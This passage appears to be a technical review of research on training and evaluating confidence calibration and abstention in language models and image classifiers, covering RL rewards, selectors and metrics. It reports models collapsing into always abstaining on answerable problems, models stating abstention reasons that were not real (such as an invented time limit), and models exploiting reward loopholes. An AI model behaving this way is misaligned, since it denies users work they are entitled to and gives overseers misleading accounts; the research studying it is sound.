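*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models exploit these loopholes. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B after training with each of four reward functions. Answering the questions requires combining several sources, some of which the researchers removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
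|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with double the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RLCR barely affected accuracy. With the double penalty, accuracy fell by more than half on hard questions and by about a sixth on easy ones, as expected from the algebra. Some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

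The double penalty in effect rewards abstaining below a threshold of 0.5, but the model didn't always apply that threshold sensibly. On one set of mathematics problems, the reward made the model give up, and accuracy dropped to almost zero at every difficulty, even though training for right answers alone gave 53% on the easy ones. On another set, the reward barely changed accuracy.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse, while keeping it optimal for the model to report its honest confidence. The trained models mostly erred in the direction that was penalized less. Such rewards could be useful if training can't reach perfect calibration and overconfidence is the more dangerous error.

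### Rewarding the ranking of answers

A calibrated confidence isn't always informative. Predictor A, for example, gave every answer 70% confidence. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces RLSR (reinforcement learning for selection reward), which rewards the model for ranking right answers above wrong ones. The method is based on the area under the risk-coverage curve.

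At each training step, RLSR ranks a batch of answers by stated confidence and gives more confident answers larger weights. In a batch of four, for example, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. RLSR rewards a right answer by its weight and penalizes a wrong one by the same amount. The batches used in training had 1,536 answers, 32 for each of 48 questions.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. On similar test questions, the most confident tenth of answers were right 66.0% of the time with RLSR, 53.5% with RLCR, and 45.5% with a reward for right answers only. RLSR had a higher calibration error than RLCR (0.24 against 0.05), but a developer with labelled examples can correct the calibration after training.

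RLSR gives a model limited reason to distinguish between degrees of confidence. If an answer has weight w and probability p of being right, its expected reward is pw − (1 − p)w = (2p − 1)w. If the other answers' ranks stay fixed, the model does best by stating the highest possible confidence whenever p is above 0.5 and the lowest whenever it is below. The best choice is therefore the same for an answer with a 60% chance of being right as for one with a 95% chance, which matters if an error would have serious consequences.

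### Why training can collapse into always abstaining

A three-way reward can match the developer's preferences exactly and still produce a useless model. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why and proposes a remedy called *GracefulRL*. The reward is 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as "I don't know", and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by answering when its probability of success is above c and falling back when it is below c.

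Suppose the reward for abstaining, c, is 0.4 and an untrained model solves 20% of its problems. An attempt then earns 0.2 on average, which is less than c, so early training makes the model more likely to abstain. As the model attempts fewer problems, it has fewer successes to learn from, and it may stop attempting problems it could have learned to solve.

Ordinary training then has almost no force to reverse this. The standard method, *policy gradient*, adjusts the model to increase its expected reward, P(success) + c × P(fallback). Take a simple model with one logit for each outcome. The push on the success logit is

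P(success) × (1 − average reward).

If the model succeeds 1% of the time and abstains 99% of the time, the average reward is 0.406. The push is then 0.01 × 0.594, or about 0.006, and it approaches zero as successes become rarer.

The researchers observed this in a maze where an agent could either search for a goal or walk to a safe square that was easy to reach. When the safe square gave a reward of 0.1, an agent trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method, almost stopped going there. At 0.2, the agent still succeeded sometimes but soon stopped improving. At 0.3 and above, it always went to the safe square. Rewarding the agent for more varied actions didn't help.

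GracefulRL instead maximizes

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that almost never succeeds gets a very low value. In the example with 1% success, the push on the success logit becomes 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594, 100 times as strong as before.

The method estimates this from a group of responses to the same problem. A right answer gets a weight of (1 − c)/(S + ε) + c/(S + F + ε), where S is the number of right answers and F the number of abstentions. An abstention gets only the second term, and an error gets 0. The constant ε makes the estimate less erratic when successes are rare. With 1 right answer, 27 abstentions and 4 errors, c = 0.4 and ε = 1, the right answer gets 0.314 and each abstention gets 0.014, so the right answer counts about 23 times as much, compared with 2.5 times under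 the original reward.

This remedy changes what the model is trained to do. Suppose its attempts at a problem succeed with probability p, and it attempts the problem a share a of the time. The objective is then (1 − c) log(ap) + c log(1 − a(1 − p)), which is highest at a = (1 − c)/(1 − p), or at a = 1 if p is above c. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the model should attempt the problem 40% of the time, whereas Chow's rule says it should always abstain. GracefulRL therefore avoids collapse partly by making the model keep guessing on some problems below the threshold. (If no response in a group succeeds, the estimate favours abstaining.)

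The proof that the push doesn't vanish also applies only to the exact objective, not to estimates from a few samples. In the maze with c = 0.8, runs with 16 or 32 attempts per maze collapsed after 5,000 steps, and only runs with 64 attempts still had some success.

### What GracefulRL achieved

Arora and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each model learned five levels of caution at once. An instruction in the prompt set the level, from "always attempt an answer" (c = 0) to "avoid guessing" (c = 0.8).

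The main test was AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The larger model answered 79.1% of all problems incorrectly under the least cautious instruction and 8.9% under the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

With an error rate of 79.1%, the model solved at most 20.9% of the problems under the least cautious instruction, and so at most 17.8% under the most cautious one. It must then have abstained on at least 73% of the problems under the most cautious instruction. At least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong, compared with about four in five under the least cautious instruction. This is a large improvement, but the model still guessed too often to maximize its reward. At c = 0.8, always abstaining earns 0.8 per problem, while this model earned at most 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.733 = 0.764. That is consistent with an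 objective that keeps some guesses.

The researchers compared GracefulRL with several other methods.

- RLOO at c = 0.4 made the 1.7B model abstain on every training problem. With GracefulRL, the same model solved 21% and abstained on 58%.
- A version of RLOO that kept the reward for abstaining below the model's current success rate failed in the opposite way. The 4B model abstained on about 30% of problems for a while, then almost stopped abstaining around step 850.
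- RLCR with a confidence threshold had a lower success rate at the same error rate for both models. Its accuracy on AIME peaked around step 400 and then declined while its Brier score kept improving. The 1.7B model gave only three confidence values on the training problems: 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

RLCR's decline doesn't contradict the algebra, which describes the best possible behaviour under the reward, not what a training run will reach.

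Before abstaining, the models often wrote that they couldn't recall a technique or had found a contradiction in their work. These explanations may not be the real reasons. In one case, the model wrote that it couldn't finish "within the time allowed", although the problem set no time limit.

GracefulRL also worked in Minesweeper, where a player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines. The fallback was to reach the last turn without hitting a mine. With c = 0.5, a 4B model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine or made an invalid move in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% after training only to win. Learning to play safely may have kept more games winnable. The model trained only to win made more errors late in the game, when a risky move was its only remaining chance of a reward.

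### Training a separate selector instead

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and train another model to decide which answers to release. Terven and colleagues tested this *selector*, the trained checker described earlier, against four versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. The versions differed in how many responses they compared at a time, how they mixed thresholds during training, and whether the penalty for an error matched the threshold in the prompt.

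The table shows results averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. TriviaQA contains trivia questions like those used in training, and NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into a search engine. Scoring uses the threshold-based rule described earlier, which gives an abstention 0 points.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
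| Prompt stating the threshold, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning (four versions) | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% | −0.027 to 0.009 | −0.077 to −0.023 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The selector outperformed calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA in all three training runs. Rescaling P(True) with a simple formula fitted to the same 8,000 labelled answers didn't help, so the selector had learned something that P(True) didn't capture.

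Reinforcement learning made the model abstain more and score much better than the untrained model. But none of the three changes that Terven and colleagues tested reliably helped. For example, matching the penalty to the stated threshold raised the score in two runs and lowered it in the third. All four versions scored lower on average than calibrated P(True), which needs much less training.

One possible reason is that the penalty can cancel out during training. If all eight responses to a question are attempts, each earns either 1 − t or −t, where t is the threshold. Training compares each reward with the average of the others, so t cancels and the model learns the same thing at every threshold. GracefulRL has the same weakness, because with no abstentions in the group, the weight of a right answer is 1/(S + ε) whatever the value of c. A model that never abstains at the start therefore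 needs a prompt or some examples that make it abstain occasionally.

These results don't refute GracefulRL, because the training conditions were very different. Each run by Terven and colleagues used about 12,000 responses of at most 32 tokens, with extended reasoning switched off, while Arora and colleagues trained the 4B model on about a million responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Working through a mathematics problem can also reveal a contradiction, whereas a model may have no way to check a fact it has only partly learned. Arora and colleagues didn't compare GracefulRL with a separately trained selector, so it is unclear which would do better on mathematics.

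The selector is the easier method to try first. Training three selectors took 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for twelve reinforcement-learning runs, although the selectors also needed prepared answers. A bad selector can be removed without affecting the language model. But a selector can only judge a finished answer, whereas an agent that edits files or plays Minesweeper has to decide before an irreversible step whether to stop.

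### Whether learned abstention carries over to other questions

The selector's score on NQ-Open was negative partly because the grading accepted only answers that matched a list. After a review of 150 responses corrected some of the grades, the score rose from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether the selector was better or worse than always abstaining.

The selector's ranking carried over to NQ-Open better than its threshold did. The selector separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.648 for P(True). That is about as well as P(True) did on TriviaQA (0.779). However, the calibration from TriviaQA made the selector's probabilities too high for these harder questions, so it released too many wrong answers. A few hundred labelled NQ-Open questions might be enough to set a better threshold without retraining the selector.

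Luo and colleagues tested transfer more broadly by training on one kind of question and testing on others. The table shows the average area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. BigMath is a set of mathematics problems, and the other questions included ones about science, trivia and common sense.

| Reward | Trained on HotPotQA: similar questions | Other questions | Trained on BigMath: similar questions | Other questions |
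|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Right answers only | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

RLSR was best in every column, but only about a fifth of its improvement over the untrained model carried over to other kinds of question. The benefit also depended on the batch size. When the researchers trained on HotPotQA with 32 questions per batch instead of 48, the result on other questions worsened from 0.41 to 0.47, which is worse than no further training. Training only for right answers worsened results on other questions in both cases.

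The transferred skill can have little practical value. Luo and colleagues applied the HotPotQA models to medical exam questions and set thresholds to reach 75% accuracy. RLSR reached 78.9% on new questions but answered only 3.0% of them, about 38 of 1,273. RLCR reached 72.2% but answered only 18 questions, so one more right answer would have put it above 75%. The test is therefore weak evidence about which method is more reliable.

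GracefulRL also had some effect on abstention outside mathematics. On AbstentionBench, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions from many fields, the 4B model's average F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. (F1 is high when most abstentions are justified and the model answers few unanswerable questions.) An ordinary instruction-trained model of the same size scored 0.590. But 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that abstained on everything would score about 0.62 on the pooled questions. Much of the increase could therefore come from abstaining more often rather than from recognizing which questions have no answer.

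Unwanted behavior can also carry over from one task to another. Ravikumar describes work by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics made a model more likely to call tools that weren't available, even though the training involved no tools. A developer who trains a model to solve problems should therefore also check whether it abstains when it should on unrelated tasks.

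These results suggest that models can learn general caution and a partly transferable ranking of their answers, but not a threshold that transfers reliably.

### How over-abstention shows

A very low error rate can be a warning sign if the model answers very few questions. At a threshold of 0.85, calibrated P(True) released two of 2,000 answers on TriviaQA. Both were right, so its selective risk, the error rate among released answers, was zero. At the same threshold, the selector released 20.9% of answers and 11.3% of those were wrong, but it had the higher score.

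The most direct test is to make the model answer the questions it abstained on. The earlier finding that GPT-4o withheld mostly right answers came from this kind of test. GracefulRL abstained on at least 73% of the AIME problems, and its success rate dropped by 3.1 points, so at most about 4% of the withheld answers would have been right, net of any problems it solved only when cautious. Its remaining weakness was guessing too often.

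It also helps to split the results by difficulty. A good model should abstain more on hard questions, but if it answers fewer of the questions it used to get right, that suggests over-abstention. Developers should make these checks throughout training, because the behaviour can change suddenly. Within a few training steps, the maze agent began to choose the safe square every time, and the 4B model had seemed stable for hundreds of steps before it stopped abstaining.

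## Testing whether the warning signal works

The measure should match the question the developer wants to answer, because the wrong measure can make a weak warning signal look good. A system that releases only two answers can have a selective risk of zero by luck, and a detector with a high AUROC may still produce mostly false alarms.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do the stated probabilities match how often the model is right? | Calibration error, Brier score |
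| Does the score rank right answers above wrong ones, or familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones? | AUROC, miss rate |
| How many errors do the model and its score let through together, averaged over all thresholds? | AURC, excess AURC, AUGRC |
| How much harm do errors and abstentions do at the threshold in use? | Average penalty |

### One ranking measured in several ways

Suppose a model answers five questions. The table lists its answers from most to least confident. The last two columns show the results if the model answers only the questions in that row and the rows above it.

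| Confidence | Result | Errors as a share of answers | Errors as a share of all five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | Wrong | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 60% | Right | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 50% | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | | 0.197 | 0.16 |

*Calibration error* is computed by sorting the answers into groups by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. With all five answers in one group, the calibration error is 10 percentage points (70% average confidence against 60% accuracy). Splitting them into two groups at 75% confidence raises it to 22 points. The result therefore depends on the grouping, and each group needs many cases.

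The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and result, and calculating it requires no groups. Here it is 0.19. A model that gave every answer 60% confidence would have no calibration error but a worse Brier score of 0.24. However, the Brier score combines calibration with ranking and doesn't work for scores that aren't probabilities, such as distances.

AUROC measures only the ranking. Three right and two wrong answers form six pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The miss rate describes the ranking at a single cutoff, where the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Its usual label is FPR@95, but some papers use that label for the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones, so the definition is worth checking before comparing figures.

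*AURC* is the area under the risk-coverage curve, calculated here as the average of the third column (0.197). Even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.13 here, because two of the five answers are wrong. *Excess AURC* subtracts this minimum, which leaves 0.067. Shin and Kim used it to compare classifiers with different accuracy, but it doesn't remove the effect of accuracy completely. A score that ranks answers at random has an AUROC of 0.5 however accurate the classifier is. Its excess AURC, however, is about 0.09 if the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and 0.31 if it is wrong 40% of the time.

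*AUGRC*, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, is the average of the last column (0.16).

A developer who knows the penalties doesn't need any of these averages. If the penalty is 5 for an error and 1 for an abstention, answering the top two questions gives a total penalty of 3, compared with 5 for answering none and 10 for answering all. If the penalty for an error is only 1.5, the best choice is to answer the top four, for a total penalty of 2.5.

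### Why a few confident errors can decide the AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed AUGRC because AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. An error near the top of the confidence ranking enters the AURC calculation when few other answers dilute it. Among 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds 10.8 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

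As a result, AURC can favour a worse ranking. The table compares three rankings of five answers, each with three right and two wrong.

| Results, from most to least confident | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, right, right, wrong | 0.50 | 0.497 | 0.24 |
| Right, wrong, right, wrong, right | 0.50 | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| Right, wrong, wrong, right, right | 0.33 | 0.413 | 0.28 |

Lower is better for AURC and AUGRC. By AURC, the ranking in the last row beats the one in the first, even though it puts fewer right answers above wrong ones. AUGRC puts them in the same order as AUROC, because for a large test set

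AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2,

where a is the accuracy. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking always lowers the result. (For the five questions above, the formula gives 0.12 instead of 0.16. The difference is (1 − a)/(2N) for N cases, so it disappears in a large test.)

Traub and colleagues found the same problem on real images. On CIFAR-10, they compared Deep Gamblers, a training method that adds an abstention output, with the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout. Deep Gamblers had the higher accuracy and the better ranking, but dropout had the better AURC. Much of the difference came from four confident errors, out of 446 in total. Both methods made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly measure labelling mistakes.

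The researchers then ranked 13 confidence scores by each measure on six datasets. The top three differed between the measures on five datasets. This shows that the choice of measure matters, but the argument for AUGRC is mathematical.

AUGRC is suited to comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold. At a fixed threshold, the quantity it is based on, errors as a share of all cases, can be misleading because it falls even if the model abstains at random. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk, the error rate among answered cases, for evaluation at a fixed threshold. For example, a developer who knows that the system will answer only its most confident 10% of cases should measure the error rate on those cases.

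### How rare events make alarms unreliable

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but AUROC and the miss rate don't. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. The table shows what happens with 10,000 inputs.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
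| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images corresponds to the first row, while a clinic or factory may be closer to the third. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half the alarms to be right. A smaller share of alarms is right when unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect. With the 64.4% miss rate reported earlier for mislabelled ImageNet images and a 5% false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in 15 would be right.

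Whether 16% is good enough depends on the penalties for errors and abstentions. If an error carries a penalty of 5 and an abstention a penalty of 1, abstaining on the flagged inputs helps only if the model would get more than 20% of them wrong. Suppose the model is always wrong on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on 5% of familiar ones. It would then get 20.3% of the flagged inputs wrong, so abstaining would barely help. If it is wrong on only 30% of unfamiliar inputs, as in the example of skin photographs with ink marks, it would get 9% of the flagged inputs wrong, and abstaining on all of them would do more harm than good.

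The detection rate is also hard to measure when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If they make up 1% of inputs, a random sample of 2,000 contains only about 20 of them. A signal that catches 19 of those 20 has a measured detection rate of 95%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. The tester can collect extra unfamiliar inputs to measure the rate more precisely, and then recalculate the share of alarms that are correct for the proportion of unfamiliar inputs expected in use.

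### Separating the data

A fair test needs four separate sets of labelled data. For a skin classifier, the steps could be as follows.

1. Train the classifier on the first set.
2. Fit the confidence score on the second, for example by choosing a temperature.
3. Set the threshold on the third.
4. Test the complete system once on the fourth.

All photographs of one patient should go into the same set, because near-copies in different sets would make the test too easy. If the clinic wants to know how the system will work elsewhere, the fourth set should include patients from hospitals that have no patients in the other three.

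The test should also include plain MSP and other simple alternatives. In the street-scene study by Kang and colleagues, a score called MetaSeg left fewer failures among the regions it kept than ranking by entropy did, in all twelve comparisons across three systems and several sets of images. But it had no established advantage over ranking regions directly by their estimated probability of failure. The entropy was calculated from this estimate, so it was low both when failure was very unlikely and when it was almost certain. Ranking by entropy can therefore keep regions that will almost certainly fail, which makes it easy to beat.

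Rounding can also make the simple alternative, maximum softmax probability (MSP), look worse than it is. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports that a vision transformer's MSP on CIFAR-10 rounded to exactly 1 for 82% of images at the usual 32-bit precision. These ties hid differences in confidence between images. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949 without changing the classifier.

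### Testing on several kinds of shift

Jaeger and colleagues ran their benchmark because four research communities were working on the same problem with different tests. Papers on failure prediction mostly tested scores on ordinary images, and papers on out-of-distribution detection mostly tested them on new classes. Neither test shows whether a score detects errors on blurred images or on unfamiliar varieties of a known class.

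The researchers trained classifiers on six datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue scans, and tested scores from all four communities. The shifts included 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes. For the unfamiliar varieties, the classifier predicted broad groups, and they left one class in each group out of training. The table shows the AURC of two scores for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100.

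| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Unfamiliar varieties of known groups | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

The Mahalanobis distance did better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse on everything else. Researchers who tested only those two sets would have recommended it. Across the whole benchmark, no method from the literature consistently beat a softmax score. Results also depended on the test in Hofman and colleagues' later benchmark, where their single network was competitive at abstention but clearly worse at detecting images far from the training data.

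Jaeger and colleagues also conclude that detectors of unfamiliar inputs do best only on new classes that look very different from the known ones. But in their own results, the distance did better than MSP on CIFAR-10 images, which resemble those in CIFAR-100, and worse on house numbers, which look nothing like the training images.

The benchmark used AURC, which Traub and colleagues, including some of the benchmark's researchers, later criticized. When they rescored the benchmark with AUGRC, its main finding that no method consistently beat MSP still held, although averaging the softmax over many dropout passes improved MSP in most settings.

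AUROC alone can also be misleading when a method changes the classifier. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the right class, had a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC on CIFAR-100 was lower (0.067 against 0.073). A method can raise its AUROC by making extra mistakes that are easy to detect, so the test has to account for accuracy.

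The benchmark offers little support for using mutual information as a sign of missing knowledge. Average entropy, which is supposed to measure inherent ambiguity, did better than mutual information on ordinary images, as expected, but mutual information didn't do better when the data shifted.

### Holding out whole datasets

Many detectors have settings that developers fit on examples of unfamiliar inputs. To check such a detector, developers usually fit the settings on half of an unfamiliar dataset and test the detector on the other half. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* shows why this isn't enough. If all the unfamiliar images in the dataset are close-ups of textures, a detector can pass by learning to recognize textures, then fail to flag traffic signs as unfamiliar.

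The researchers compared this check with a stricter one, in which they fitted the detector on several unfamiliar datasets and tested it on another that they had not used for fitting. They used 11 ImageNet classifiers and six kinds of network trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives the average AUROC.

| What the researchers fitted | CIFAR-100: known dataset | CIFAR-100: new dataset | ImageNet: known dataset | ImageNet: new dataset |
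|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| A linear rule on 13 summary numbers | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
| A linear rule on all features | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.989 | 0.917 |

Fitting a linear rule on all the features seems to raise the AUROC by 0.137 on CIFAR-100, but on a new dataset the same rule does worse than a score that needs no fitting. On ImageNet, about a quarter of the apparent gain remains.

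A linear rule learns the direction in feature space from the familiar images to the unfamiliar ones it was fitted on. Other unfamiliar datasets may lie in different directions, which is consistent with the earlier finding that the feature directions best suited to ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

The loss depended more on whether the inputs revealed which known class an image was close to than on the number of parameters. With that information, the rule can learn, for example, that the unfamiliar images tend to look like trucks, which is useful only for that dataset. When the researchers kept the 13 inputs but raised the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000, the gap between the two checks grew by only 1.6 percentage points, so the loss isn't ordinary overfitting from having too many parameters.

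Fitting on a larger number of unfamiliar datasets reduced the gap but didn't close it. Using one designated dataset to choose a single constant, as many papers do, did not measurably inflate the results. A developer can therefore tune one setting on sample images, but needs to test anything more flexible on a dataset from a new source.

### Scoring errors and unfamiliar inputs together

A system in use receives a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and it can fail on both. When Jaeger and colleagues tested on new classes, they left out errors on familiar inputs so that the result would reflect only the new classes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) count both kinds of failure. Their system scores the familiarity of the input and the reliability of the answer separately, and it answers only if both are high enough. Any answer to an unfamiliar input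 counts as an error, as does a wrong answer to a familiar one.

They summarize the results in two ways. *DS-AURC* takes the lowest error rate that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of coverage, then averages over all levels. *DS-F1* is the best balance that any pair achieves between the share of released answers that are right and the share of familiar inputs that get a right answer. ("DS" stands for double scoring.)

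A training method can improve the results of one test and worsen those of another. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 77.8% and improved the detection of handwritten digits as unfamiliar images, but it worsened the ranking of errors on familiar images. On the joint test with unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, ordinary training did clearly better when maximum softmax probability (MSP) was the only score. Its DS-AURC was 0.202, against 0.258 for CutMix (lower is better).

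Adding a detector to MSP helped mostly when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images. On ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis distance reduced the area from 0.098 to 0.077 with far images and from 0.241 to 0.226 with near ones. The distance alone was slightly worse than MSP, so the two scores must have detected different failures. The best DS-F1 scores rose by less than one percentage point.

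Better training had a larger effect on near images. On CIFAR-100, the best additional score lowered the area from 0.202 to 0.196. A training recipe called SURE+, which combines strong image augmentation with averaging of the network's weights, lowered it to 0.173 with MSP alone. SURE+ also raised accuracy to 81.7%, so part of the reduction in area comes from making fewer errors.

The reported advantage of two scores over one is partly automatic. Setting one threshold to accept everything leaves only the other score in use, so the best pair of thresholds can't do worse than the best single threshold on the same data. Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a more convincing test, in which they chose the thresholds in advance with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, then tested on handwritten digits. ReAct is a detector that limits unusually large feature values before scoring. The table gives F1 as a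 percentage.

| Scores used | Thresholds chosen on CIFAR-10 | Best thresholds for the digits |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using two scores still worked best, but the advantage over MSP alone fell from 4.7 points to 1.6. The thresholds transferred badly. The best confidence threshold was 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.37 on the digits.

Unlike AUROC, these joint measures also depend on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test. The two near datasets for ImageNet contain about 55,000 unfamiliar images, compared with 50,000 familiar ones. If only one input in 100 were unfamiliar in actual use, a different method could be best. Results from tests with different proportions also aren't comparable. On CIFAR-100, F1 was lower with far images than with near ones, although near images are generally considered harder to detect. This may be because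 the far test had a larger share of unfamiliar images, which would lower F1 even if each image were just as easy to detect.

### Unanswerable questions and factual questions

Language models need two separate tests of abstention. One uses questions that have no definite answer, and the other uses factual questions whose answers the model may not know.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of unanswerable questions, with answerable questions for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer yet, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out necessary information, such as the speed when asking how long a 300-kilometre journey takes. Others ask for a subjective judgement or rely on outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

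The 24% average decline in abstention after reasoning training, mentioned earlier, comes from this benchmark. The decline occurred even in mathematics and science, the fields that such training targets. It was measured on only two pairs of models, so it is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how large it usually is. Ravikumar describes a likely mechanism, in which a model uses the extra reasoning to make up the missing information. In the journey example, it might assume a speed of 100 kilometres an hour and confidently answer three hours.

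*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal signal that a problem can't be solved, but that this signal often doesn't affect their answers. If so, testing only the final answer can't show whether the signal is missing or unused. The developer would also need to examine the activations, because training may be enough to make a model use a signal it already has, but a missing signal has to be created first.

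AbstentionBench covers only models from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. The AA-Omniscience leaderboard, which tests factual questions, includes 2026 models. GPT-6 Astra leads with a score of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

The leaderboard's penalty of one point per error is mild for some uses. Fable 5.1 gets 67% of the questions right and about 24% wrong. Its score would be about 19 if each error lost 2 points, and about −29 if each error lost 4 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.8. A system that never answers gets zero, and Fable 5.1 would fall to that score at a penalty of 67/24, or about 2.8 points. This calculation assumes that the model would answer the same questions under every rule, but a good model would answer fewer questions if the prompt stated a higher penalty.

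Anyone can redo this calculation for another penalty if the leaderboard publishes the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A single combined score isn't enough, because a score of 44 could come from 44% right and none wrong, or from 72% right and 28% wrong.

### Wrong answer keys, memorized questions and silent systems

Some answers count as errors only because the answer key is wrong. Ravikumar cites a review of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, that found mistakes in 6.49% of its questions on average and 57% of those on virology, though the virology sample was small. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly with 99% confidence, but 65 of the answers in the key are wrong. The model then appears overconfident, with an error rate of 6.5%. A stricter confidence threshold won't lower that rate, because the false errors are spread evenly through the ranking.

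Wrong answer keys also reward the wrong behaviour. A model that repeats the key's mistake gets a point, while one that abstains because the question makes no sense gets nothing. Checking the most confident errors by hand is a good place to start, since they affect AURC the most and are often not real errors.

Image tests have a similar problem when an "unfamiliar" dataset contains classes the system already knows. If images from those classes stay in, the system loses points for answering them correctly. Li, Sha and colleagues removed 2,502 such images from their near test for CIFAR-100 and 1,305 from the far test.

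If test questions appear in a model's training data, they can make a useless confidence score look informative. Suppose a model has memorized 200 of 1,000 questions and answers them correctly with complete confidence. It gets half of the other 800 right, and its confidence is unrelated to which ones. The AUROC is 0.5 on those 800 questions but 0.67 on the whole test, because the memorized answers all have the highest confidence. To avoid this, testers need questions written after the model's training data was collected, or material that was never public, such as the unpublished ligands that Kim and colleagues used for co-folding models.

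A system can also score well by refusing too much. Abstaining on every question gives an F1 score of about 0.62 on AbstentionBench, because 44.7% of its questions are unanswerable. If only 5% were, the same strategy would score 0.10. The share of unanswerable questions also affects the results of a more selective model. If a model abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones, 76% of its abstentions are justified on the benchmark, but only 17% would be if 5% of questions were unanswerable.

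For someone with a different mix of questions, the two rates, 80% and 20%, are more useful than the F1 score. The count should also exclude refusals that follow a safety policy, which Ravikumar treats as a separate behaviour. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may know the answer, so its refusal is not evidence of whether it recognizes its own errors.
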